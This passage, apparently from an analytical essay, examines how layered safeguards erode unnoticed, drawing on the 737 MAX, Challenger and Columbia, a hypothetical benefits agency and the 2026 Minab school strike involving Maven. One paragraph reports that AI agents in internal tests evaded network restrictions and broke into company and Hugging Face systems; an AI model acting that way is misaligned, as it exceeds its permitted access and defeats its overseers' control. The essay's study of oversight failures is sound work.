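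Good evidence supports the third premise. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. A separate committee advising the Transportation Department found that nobody had presented an assessment of the whole system's operational risk, and that no rule required one.

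Boeing may have caused some of this ignorance deliberately. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact." They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name, called it new, and let FAA staff observe the expanded version in flight tests. The committee found it hard to say whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had used poor judgment. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them the following year.

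People can conceal part of a combined risk without having accepted the whole. In 2013 MCAS was still the mild version, and the employees who played it down were trying to avoid extra training and paperwork. There is no sign that they had worked out what would happen if a stronger MCAS, a single sensor and uninformed pilots came together. But by hiding information about MCAS, they made it less likely that anyone else would work it out.

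### Missing owners and misplaced blame

Three established ideas are easy to confuse with this argument. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Of the three ideas, this comes closest to describing a missing owner, since each of the agency's managers contributed a fifth of the outcome and none chose the whole. But Thompson was mainly asking how to assign responsibility for what officials had done. An agency can have this problem even if somebody did assess the joint state, because it may still be unclear how much blame each contributor deserves.

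In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own behavior through experience, its makers and operators may be unable to do either, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Here too an owner is missing, but for the machine's behavior rather than for the safeguards around it. MCAS is not an example, because it followed fixed rules that its designers could have worked through. The agency's managers couldn't appeal to the gap either. They might not be able to predict which claims the AI system will get wrong, but they could still find out how many checks it has to pass.

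Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputations of the system and its makers. The MAX's pilots were in this position. The committee's report has a section called "The Pilot Response Blame Game," and the Joint Authorities Technical Review confirmed that the crews had not reacted as Boeing assumed and concluded that regulators should reexamine the assumption. If the agency wrongly stopped somebody's payments, the caseworker whose name was on the file would be the obvious person to blame, but disciplining her would leave the other four changes in place.

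Plain concealment differs from all three because somebody knows about a risk and hides it. If that person understood the combined state of the safeguards and had the power to act on it, the risk did have an owner. An investigator should look for concealment before concluding that nobody decided to accept the risk.

### Whether the person at the top always owns the risk

Many people will feel that this argument lets leaders off too easily. A chief executive, minister or board is in charge of the whole organization, so they are responsible for the joint state of its safeguards whether or not they looked at it. They also created the conditions that the third premise describes. The head of the benefits agency chose to split the safeguards among five managers and told each to save money. At Boeing, avoiding simulator training for pilots was a design objective, and the chief project engineer had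 a role in enforcing it. Accepting ignorance as an excuse would also give leaders a reason not to find out about the risks.

Much of this is right, but it concerns who should answer for the result, not whether anyone decided to run the risk. The chief project engineer was formally responsible for approving MCAS, and he did approve it. But he could not have weighed the danger of one bad sensor activating it repeatedly if he didn't know that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate more than once. Someone with formal responsibility for a risk doesn't decide to accept it unless they also have the information, or at least a duty to look for it.

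Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information and proposes the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to companies that buy AI systems for advice. The vendor's training limits which recommendations a system will make, and the buyer can change the prompts but not the training. Park tested several language models on business dilemmas and compared one model before and after its safety and values training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances called for it. Managers remain accountable for the decision, but part of the control over it has moved to the vendor. The experiments don't measure what managers do with the advice, which they could reject. Still, the agency's head would have even less real authority if the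 summary of the five safeguards came from such a system.

Thompson also rejected the idea that responsibility automatically belongs to the most senior official. Officials at the top often have little control over what their subordinates do, and a leader who publicly takes responsibility may be performing a ritual that has no consequences for them. Thompson wanted to hold each official responsible for what that person had done or failed to do.

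On that standard, a leader who should have asked about the joint state of the safeguards and didn't is negligent, even though they never decided to accept the risk. Punishing a leader who knowingly took the risk may deter the next one from doing the same, but replacing a leader who never saw the figures does little if the successor won't see them either. A leader who turned down briefings or left warnings unread is closer to one who knowingly took the risk, so an investigator should find out what information the leader was offered as well as what they knew.

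### Who can say no in AI development

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask the same question about the companies that build the most advanced AI. They argue that people hand over control one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. In their view, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and must answer for failing to do so. They want each company to say publicly who inside it can stop a model's training or release, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An adequate answer would include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way of stopping that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has).

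In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. This would give the evaluators information, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators could still only look and warn. As of October, the researchers could identify no leading AI developer that had described giving an outsider the power to stop anything. People inside the companies may lack that power too. Barkett and colleagues argue that red teams, whose members attack a model to find its flaws, may document those flaws without having the authority to change a release. They also cite safety researchers who left AI companies and complained that products had come first. These accounts are worrying, but people who resign in protest may not be typical of those who stay.

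People can also have information before they understand what it means. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Someone with the information, the power and a duty to act may still fail to stop a dangerous situation. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and raised concerns about it for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this case to argue that a power to stop needs to be used or tested. The case also bears on the premises above, because it shows that a dangerous situation can continue even when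 it has an owner.

The paper discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and it acknowledges that the theories it draws on do not establish that its measures would work. The first measure is to attach a named person to every consequential decision. This would make it harder for a committee to obscure who is responsible for a decision, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for the joint state. An outside supervisor who read all of the benefits agency's records might add the five changes together. Without one, each of the five named managers would still have a separate calculation showing one accident in 133 years.

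## Why the weakening goes unnoticed until it is normal

An outside supervisor who added up the five changes would probably be warning about accidents at an agency that had never had one. If the safeguards then got a little worse, until each missed 30% of dangerous errors, 0.243% of those errors would get past all five. With 300 dangerous errors a year, the agency would still have a 48% chance of a year without an accident.

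A sound agency, whose safeguards each miss 10% and fail independently, has a 99.7% chance of a quiet year. A quiet year is therefore only about twice as likely at the sound agency as at the weakened one. Someone who starts out thinking an agency is equally likely to be sound or weakened should be 67% confident that it is sound after one quiet year, and would need about four quiet years to reach 95%.

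### What a clean record can rule out

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. If the risk is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher risk would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A year without an accident at the agency covers 300 dangerous errors, so it rules out only joint miss rates above 1%, which would mean more than three accidents a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.001% would take 300,000 dangerous errors without an accident, or a thousand years.

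Even this is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the risk stays constant. If the safeguards have been weakening, the agency was safer in the early years of its clean record than it is now. The agency also can't count its trials properly, because it knows only about the dangerous errors that somebody caught.

Near misses would give an earlier warning. If all five safeguards examined every error, the number caught by only one would rise from about one every seven years to eight or nine a year as the safeguards weakened. But in most organizations the first safeguard to catch an error removes it, so nobody learns whether the others would have caught it too.

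### A baseline that moves

The agency could watch each safeguard directly instead of waiting for accidents. Suppose it measures verification's miss rate every week, and the rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.4 percentage points a week. An alarm sounds if the rate is more than 5 points above the average of the previous 12 weeks.

This alarm never sounds. The 12-week average lags six and a half weeks behind the current figure, which rises 0.4 points a week, so the gap between them settles at 6.5 × 0.4 = 2.6 points. By week 50 the caseworkers miss 30% of errors, but the average has risen to 27.4%. An alarm that compared each week with the original 10% would have sounded in week 13.

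The first alarm won't sound for any decline slower than about 0.77 percentage points a week, and a safeguard declining at just under that rate could go from missing 10% of errors to missing half of them in a year. Averaging over a longer period helps. If the agency used the previous 52 weeks instead, the alarm would sound in week 15.

The rise would be harder to detect at the agency than in the example, because the agency has only about six dangerous errors a week. One extra miss would move the weekly rate by 17 percentage points, so a rise of 0.4 points would be impossible to see in any short run of figures.

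People have good reason to use moving baselines, because conditions change. Claims may be harder in winter, and an alarm tied to an old standard can go off constantly. A test on loan data shows how bad this can get. Lenders may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and until then they can watch only their model's inputs and outputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) examines whether such monitoring can detect a decline in the evidence that an automated system is working as intended.

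Solozobov trained a simple model on loans made through the American lender Lending Club in 2008, then compared each later year through 2018 with 2008, using 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked the applicants' characteristics, the model's scores and two measures of how certain its predictions were. The overall alert reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there for the remaining seven years, though nobody had tampered with the data. The alert had some basis, since the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But after years of the same warning, staff would learn nothing new from another. Solozobov calls this a stress test, because a real lender would normally update its model.

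He then deliberately corrupted the data. Adding random noise to the applicants' details changed the monitors' readings. Switching up to a quarter of the outcomes, so that repaid loans counted as defaults and defaults as repaid, changed none of them. This was inevitable, because a monitor that doesn't use outcomes will calculate the same number from the same applicants. The experiment confirms the mathematics but does not measure how often such changes occur. The benefits agency would have the same blind spot if a new law changed who qualified. The claims and the system's answers would look the same as before, but more of the answers would be wrong.

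Even the noise was easier to detect than it would be in practice, because Solozobov had a clean copy of the data for comparison. He also notes that other substitutes for outcomes, such as rejection rates and manual review volume, can miss gradual drift that stays within the tolerated range. This is another instance of the moving-baseline problem.

### When people rarely find anything

Caseworkers see the original documents, so they could notice a wrong decision that no statistical monitor would flag. But people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

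Later researchers asked whether this was just haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could go back and correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then found it in simulated baggage screening. Several of their attempts to eliminate it failed, though short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped. Their analysis suggested that people see about as well as before but become less willing to say they have found something.

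The best test with professionals comes from breast-cancer screening. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. All of this work concerns images, so we can only guess how large the effect is among people reading benefit files.

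If it were as large, a better AI system could make the agency less safe. Suppose the system improves until it makes 30 dangerous errors a year instead of 300. If rarity raises only verification's miss rate, from 10% to 30%, the agency comes out well ahead. But the analysts and the manager also spend their days looking at decisions that are nearly all correct. If all three of their miss rates rise to 30%, and the safeguards still fail independently, the agency can expect

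30 × 0.3³ × 0.1² = 0.0081 accidents a year,

compared with 0.003 before. It would have nearly three times as many accidents from a tenth as many errors.

### Success before and after correction

The agency might look at the AI system's success rate, but the figure depends on where in the process somebody measures it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates raw success, the share of outputs that are right before anyone corrects them, from corrected success, the share that are right afterward. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, then

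corrected success = raw success + (1 − raw success) × *c*.

In Azevedo's example, a system is right 66.7% of the time, and its reviewers catch 70% of its errors. Their corrections raise the accuracy to 90%, so anyone who sees only that figure will overestimate the system's own accuracy by 35%. Azevedo calls this masking.

Masking can hide a decline completely. Suppose the agency's system falls from getting 90% of stop orders right to 80%, and the caseworkers respond by catching 95% of the wrong ones instead of 90%. Corrected success stays at 99%, but the caseworkers now have twice as many mistakes to catch. If they slip back to catching 90%, twice as many wrong orders will get through as at the start.

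This same system looked better than it was when the agency counted the errors that caseworkers found, because they checked poorly and missed some. Counting the errors left after correction can also make the system look better than it is, because careful caseworkers will have fixed many of its mistakes. To measure the system's own errors, someone has to judge a sample of its decisions before any are corrected, and do so more carefully than the caseworkers do.

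In Azevedo's simulations, rules that relied on corrected success gave an AI system 36% more authority than its raw performance justified. The simulations are based on the same equations as the theory and assume that reviewers always catch the same share of errors, so the 36% is not an estimate for any real workplace, but the distinction between corrected success and raw performance doesn't depend on that figure.

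### Whether a safeguard exists and whether it works

An auditor at the agency could confirm that analysts were on duty, that a caseworker had initialed every file and that claimants had the appeals panel's address. Each safeguard could still be missing 30% of errors. The audit of the 737 MAX's certification likewise found that Boeing and its regulator had followed established processes.

An audit can mislead if it takes its facts from the system it is supposed to check. In 1999 the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, which produced false discrepancies in the accounts of local branches. Staff logged, audited and acted on those figures for years, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attributes the delay in recognizing the problem to an audit function that treated Horizon's output as the truth.

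Bajaj uses the title phrase for any failure during which every measurement in use looks as it would if the system were working. In one example, a bug in a popular library for training language models corrupted the training calculations while the usual measures of progress kept improving. Nobody noticed until a contributor compared the code with another developer's published specification.

Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share could be higher, because failures that nobody discovered can't appear in the list, or lower, because long-hidden failures may be more likely to end up in court and so in the public record. Bajaj judges that most of the failures in several categories were detectable in principle, but that the organizations hadn't installed the monitors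 that would have caught them.

Monitors also get worse over time. Suppose the AI system makes 300 dangerous errors a year and the agency's analysts flag 90% of them, producing 270 alerts. The system then gets worse and makes 450 errors a year, while the analysts lose staff and flag only 60%, which also produces 270 alerts. The manager sees no change in alerts, but the analysts now miss 180 errors a year instead of 30.

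NASA weakened its monitoring in the years before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, the agency cut its safety staff while the shuttle was flying more often, and it handed more oversight to contractors. The safety office could not run its own tests, so it had to rely on the engineers it was overseeing. An outside panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally. Problems reached either group only if NASA's engineers had already defined them as serious.

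### Trust that outruns the evidence

Without this evidence, people keep judging the system by their own experience. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term calibration debt for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Because satisfactory experiences come every day and failures bad enough to correct the impression are rare, people may first notice the mismatch when a great deal is at stake.

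A caseworker who has approved 500 stop orders in a row without finding a mistake will probably feel sure of the system. Even if she checked every one perfectly, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 0.6%. If she stopped opening the original documents after the first hundred, the other 400 provide no evidence, and the limit is 3%. Her trust could also become excessive without growing, if new kinds of claim made the system less reliable. Kasneci and Kasneci offer calibration debt as a hypothesis. They sketch how the two curves might separate but measure neither. Calibration debt would be hard to measure because the people involved don't know how much reliance evidence would justify.

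### How damaged O-rings became acceptable

An organization can also see the warning signs, discuss them at length and get used to them. Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint and putty shielding the rings from hot gas. On the cold morning of January 28, 1986, a joint failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reported later that year that the joints had had problems since the 1970s.

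Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as an example of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls expecting "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind." Instead, she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had consistently followed it. Her explanation was the normalization of deviance, the process by which a departure from a safety standard comes to be accepted. In Vaughan's view, NASA's standard shifted even though people followed the procedure, unlike in practical drift, where people stop following the written procedure.

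*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence that NASA repeated flight after flight. Engineers found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. If the shuttle then flew and came back, the damage they had accepted became a precedent for the next review.

At first, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. By that standard, the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, was a failure, because gas eroded a ring about 0.28 inches thick to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began tests. The shuttle kept flying, and nobody reported the damage to the top-level review for the next flight.

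In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted test results showing that a joint could open under pressure far enough to leave the second O-ring useless. It stopped classifying the two rings as redundant. The shuttle's rules required a backup, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983.

After a flight in February 1984 damaged rings in two joints, the engineers calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so the margin was only about 5%. From then on, reviewers could compare new damage with 0.090 inches instead of with zero.

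The January 1985 launch was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F. Soot blew past the first ring in several joints, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told NASA that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable." Its argument relied partly on the second ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

In April 1985 a flight exceeded the erosion limit of 0.090 inches. In a joint at the rocket's nozzle, the first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second began to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint," which he understood to mean that reviewers had to address the problem before every flight. But the limit applied only to a ring that had sealed, and the engineers soon concluded that this ring had been bad and that the leak test had missed it because the pressure was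 too low. They tested later nozzle joints at a higher pressure, and Mulloy waived the constraint for each remaining flight, including *Challenger*'s.

Mulloy testified that reviewers asked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base." This test works like the moving baseline but is worse in one respect, because an average can fall after a few good weeks, while the most damage anyone has accepted can only rise. Commission member Robert Hotz suggested that the criteria for flight had gone up along with the experience of damage, and Mulloy agreed.

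The leak test checked the seal but could damage another safeguard, the putty, because air forced into the joint could blow holes in it. During launch, the holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. NASA tested the joints between segments at lower pressure for the first nine flights, and inspectors found damage there on only one flight. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had damage there. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal more reliably.

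### Why nobody called a halt

People inside NASA saw each piece of damage as one event in a long series, which Vaughan argues made the damage hard to interpret. Several good flights often followed a bad one, which suggested the latest fix had worked. Some damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the record cold of January 1985. Once damage became frequent, it looked like normal behavior for the machine.

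Money and time also affected what people worried about. One booster manager told Vaughan that the rockets' parachutes had taken up far more of the working day than the O-rings, because a failed parachute would sink an expensive booster, while O-ring erosion had no such cost.

The officials who could have grounded the shuttle depended on reports from lower levels of review. At the lowest level, engineers could argue all day over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. In February 1985, after the coldest flight, the top-level review included a single reference to the damage, which called it acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy" and did not mention the temperature.

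The same thing could happen at the benefits agency without a crisis. Suppose each safeguard passes its yearly review if its miss rate has risen by no more than 2 percentage points since the year before. After five years, every safeguard could miss 20% of errors instead of 10% and still have passed every review. If the safeguards failed independently, their joint miss rate would be 32 times as high. A manager hired in the fifth year would learn that 20% was normal.

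### Whether Vaughan lets NASA off too easily

The Commission blamed individuals more than Vaughan does. The NASA history *Power to Explore* summarizes its finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to act promptly or to inform senior officials. The written warnings are the best evidence for this. A Marshall memo of January 1979 called Thiokol's defense of the joint "completely unacceptable." In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote of an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. That October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!"

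Vaughan replies that outsiders misread such documents. "Catastrophe," a word Boisjoly also used, was an official category at NASA, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. She also found that Boisjoly and Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who had criticized the joint since 1977, both considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the night before the launch. Her point about categories is convincing for a form but less so for Boisjoly's memo, in which he asked for a dedicated team and described what would happen without one. Vaughan also accuses the Commission of misreporting a 1977 memo in which Ray described "no change" to the design, rather than the design itself, as unacceptable. However, the Commission does quote "no change" in its chapter on the joint's history, where it also identifies Ray as the true author of the 1979 memo.

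They also disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. Commission members were angry that Mulloy had repeatedly waived the launch constraint, but Vaughan shows that a waiver at NASA was a signed record of an extra review, not a decision to ignore the problem. However, NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never heard of this one. And on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, somebody recorded the problem as closed. Thiokol had proposed closing it while work to fix the joint was still under way, and one of its engineers said Marshall had asked it to. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal and that the entry was an error. Because of that entry, the reviewers of *Challenger*'s flight were not reminded of the problem. NASA followed its procedures less consistently than Vaughan suggests, although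 neither lapse shows that anybody expected the flight to fail.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival seems to justify another turn. Vaughan rightly objects that the engineers also relied on analysis, but Sally Ride, an astronaut and physicist on the Commission, found a serious weakness in it. She told Mulloy that when the nozzle ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum, the similar calculation for the joints between segments should have become suspect too. The flight record was also weak evidence of safety. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and by the rule of three such a record can't exclude a risk of about one in eight per flight.

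Gradual normalization explains the years before the accident better than it explains the last night. On January 27, Thiokol's engineers and managers openly disagreed: the engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the managers overruled them. But both sides still had the habit of looking only at damage, so they compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure is somewhat weaker because the Commission drew its dividing line after the accident, but NASA already had the evidence the engineers needed in its files.

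Accepting a departure from a standard, like practical drift, isn't always harmful. Designers guess how much a part can tolerate, and experience may show that it tolerates more. NASA found anomalies on every shuttle mission and stopped flying to fix the ones it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. The O-rings look different because the limits rose while the evidence was getting worse, though this is easier to see after somebody has sorted the record by what mattered.

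*Challenger* is also an imperfect example of a compound safety failure. The Commission traced the problem to a faulty design, so the joint was probably never an adequate safeguard. Instead, the standard for judging the joint and the reviews that applied that standard weakened.

### Columbia and other industries

Foam insulation had been breaking off shuttle fuel tanks for years, and engineers had come to regard it as something the shuttle could survive. In January 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her theory, a piece struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. A few days later the program's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had reorganized its safety offices after *Challenger*, but according to Vaughan, some were still funded by the activities they oversaw. The official investigators found few differences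 between the organizational causes of the two accidents.

Columbia is better evidence for Vaughan's theory than Challenger, the accident that inspired it, because Columbia happened after she published the theory. It is not an independent test, though, because Vaughan worked on the investigators' staff and their comparison of the two accidents drew on her book. Both accidents also happened at NASA, so they could reflect something peculiar to that agency.

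Barkett and colleagues, who apply the idea to AI companies, cite a systematic review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review found consistent signs of the same process in every industry, so it is probably not peculiar to NASA. But the review doesn't establish how common the process is, because a hospital that noticed a bad habit in its first month and stopped it would probably never appear in such a study.

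## The Minab school strike examined safeguard by safeguard

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, when the Iranian school week begins, so the building was full of children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon investigated the strike but had still not released its findings by November 26. Much less is public about the strike than about the *Challenger* disaster, for which the investigating commission published its evidence within the year.

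Most of what the public knows comes from officials who described the investigation anonymously. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. They may have reasons to spread the blame, and outsiders can't check their statements against the investigators' report.

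Reported death tolls differ. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a full investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. The general submitted a report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

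### A record ten years out of date

The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had its own website and appeared on online maps, according to the Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still labeled the building a military target when it passed its data to Centcom.

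Someone should have verified that label. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that intelligence officers are supposed to check older DIA data against newer satellite images, and that Centcom's officers are also responsible for checking what they receive. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab. A reviewer who saw only a recent image and an old label might not have noticed anything odd, because the new walls and entrance are obvious only next to an older picture.

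In July, CNN reported that the military's platform for developing targets also had alerts on records that needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarizes the report. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had first updated the intelligence on mobile and more threatening sites, and they ran out of time for many fixed ones.

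That order of work was sensible, since a missile launcher, unlike a building, can move overnight. But a building's use can change, which becomes more likely the longer its record goes unchecked. The DIA had also given the Iranian navy lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that "the United States does not target civilians." Centcom referred questions to the investigation. Neither reply addresses the warnings. It would help to know what share of the first day's targets had an alert. If only a few did, commanders ignored a specific warning they could have checked quickly. If most did, the alert would have been little help in choosing which records to recheck, and the commanders' real choice was whether to attack that day with a largely unchecked list.

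### The people who would have looked for civilians

In August 2021, an American strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The following year, the Pentagon adopted a plan called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response and eventually assigned about 200 people to it, according to ProPublica. Before an attack, they were supposed to map where civilians were and update the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Afterward, they were to investigate reports of harm and turn the lessons into training. The program therefore provided a way to verify individual targets and to monitor how the military chose them.

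The program shrank by about 90% in 2025 under Hegseth, who made "lethality" a priority. Its hub near Washington, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026), reports that its own staff of about 40 fell by roughly two-thirds. Several news organizations reported that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Centcom's spokesman, Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person was assigned to the work but gave no other figure. ProPublica's reporting may explain the discrepancy, since its sources said Centcom had refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

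Officials told Bloomberg that no member of these teams reviewed the school site. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. A review might not have prevented the strike. A team member who looked at an ordinary online map would have seen a school, but one who relied on the DIA's record would have made the same mistake as everyone else.

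Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the center, told the Associated Press that people there knew in 2024 that the no-strike list was out of date. He said they had been discussing an update, but the work stopped after the cuts. Bryant lost his job in those cuts and has criticized them publicly, so he is not a neutral witness, though his admission about 2024 reflects poorly on the program he is defending. Nobody has said publicly whether the school was on the list.

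Monitoring should also help the military learn from a strike that has gone wrong. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) describes three stages of review that normally follow a notable attack. Analysts completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike. The third, in which the DIA examines all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Centcom also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still choosing targets could have used it. By April 8 the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

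A US official told Cohen that the command investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another of Cohen's sources disagreed and suggested a different motive. In 2025 a third-stage review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, and the DIA's director later lost his job. If leaders did avoid the Minab review for that reason, weak accountability would have weakened monitoring.

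### What people expected of Maven

The Maven Smart System is military software made by Palantir, an American data company. It combines more than 150 sources of data into one picture of the battlefield, and commanders use it to choose targets, match them with weapons and coordinate attacks. Klare writes that Maven has included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024 and can list and rank possible targets. The Minab site was still labeled a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with many others, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day of strikes. Staff took hours to prepare such lists in earlier wars, but they did much of that work in minutes before the attack on Iran.

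The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said people who use such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

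A competence bound would have limited Maven to cases it could handle reliably, for example by stopping it from recommending any target whose record nobody had checked in the past year. No public account mentions such a rule. Users seem to have believed Maven had an ability that its supplier says it never promised. This resembles automation complacency, though nobody has published evidence of how closely Centcom's staff checked Maven's recommendations before or during the war.

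After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. The staff's expectation was therefore plausible but premature. Writing down what Maven did not check would have taken very little effort.

The reports of misplaced trust in Maven are hard to reconcile with CNN's report about the alerts. A commander who had seen and dismissed a warning about old data could not also have been relying on Maven to provide one. Perhaps different people were involved, and staff took the absence of a warning in Maven as clearance while their superiors overrode alerts in another system. Or perhaps the alerts did not carry over from the database into Maven. The officials quoted so far have not explained the discrepancy.

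### Whether AI caused the strike

Officials disagreed about AI's part from the beginning. In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake looked like ordinary human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later, Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school. By September, officials in the Pentagon investigation were listing overreliance on AI among the causes.

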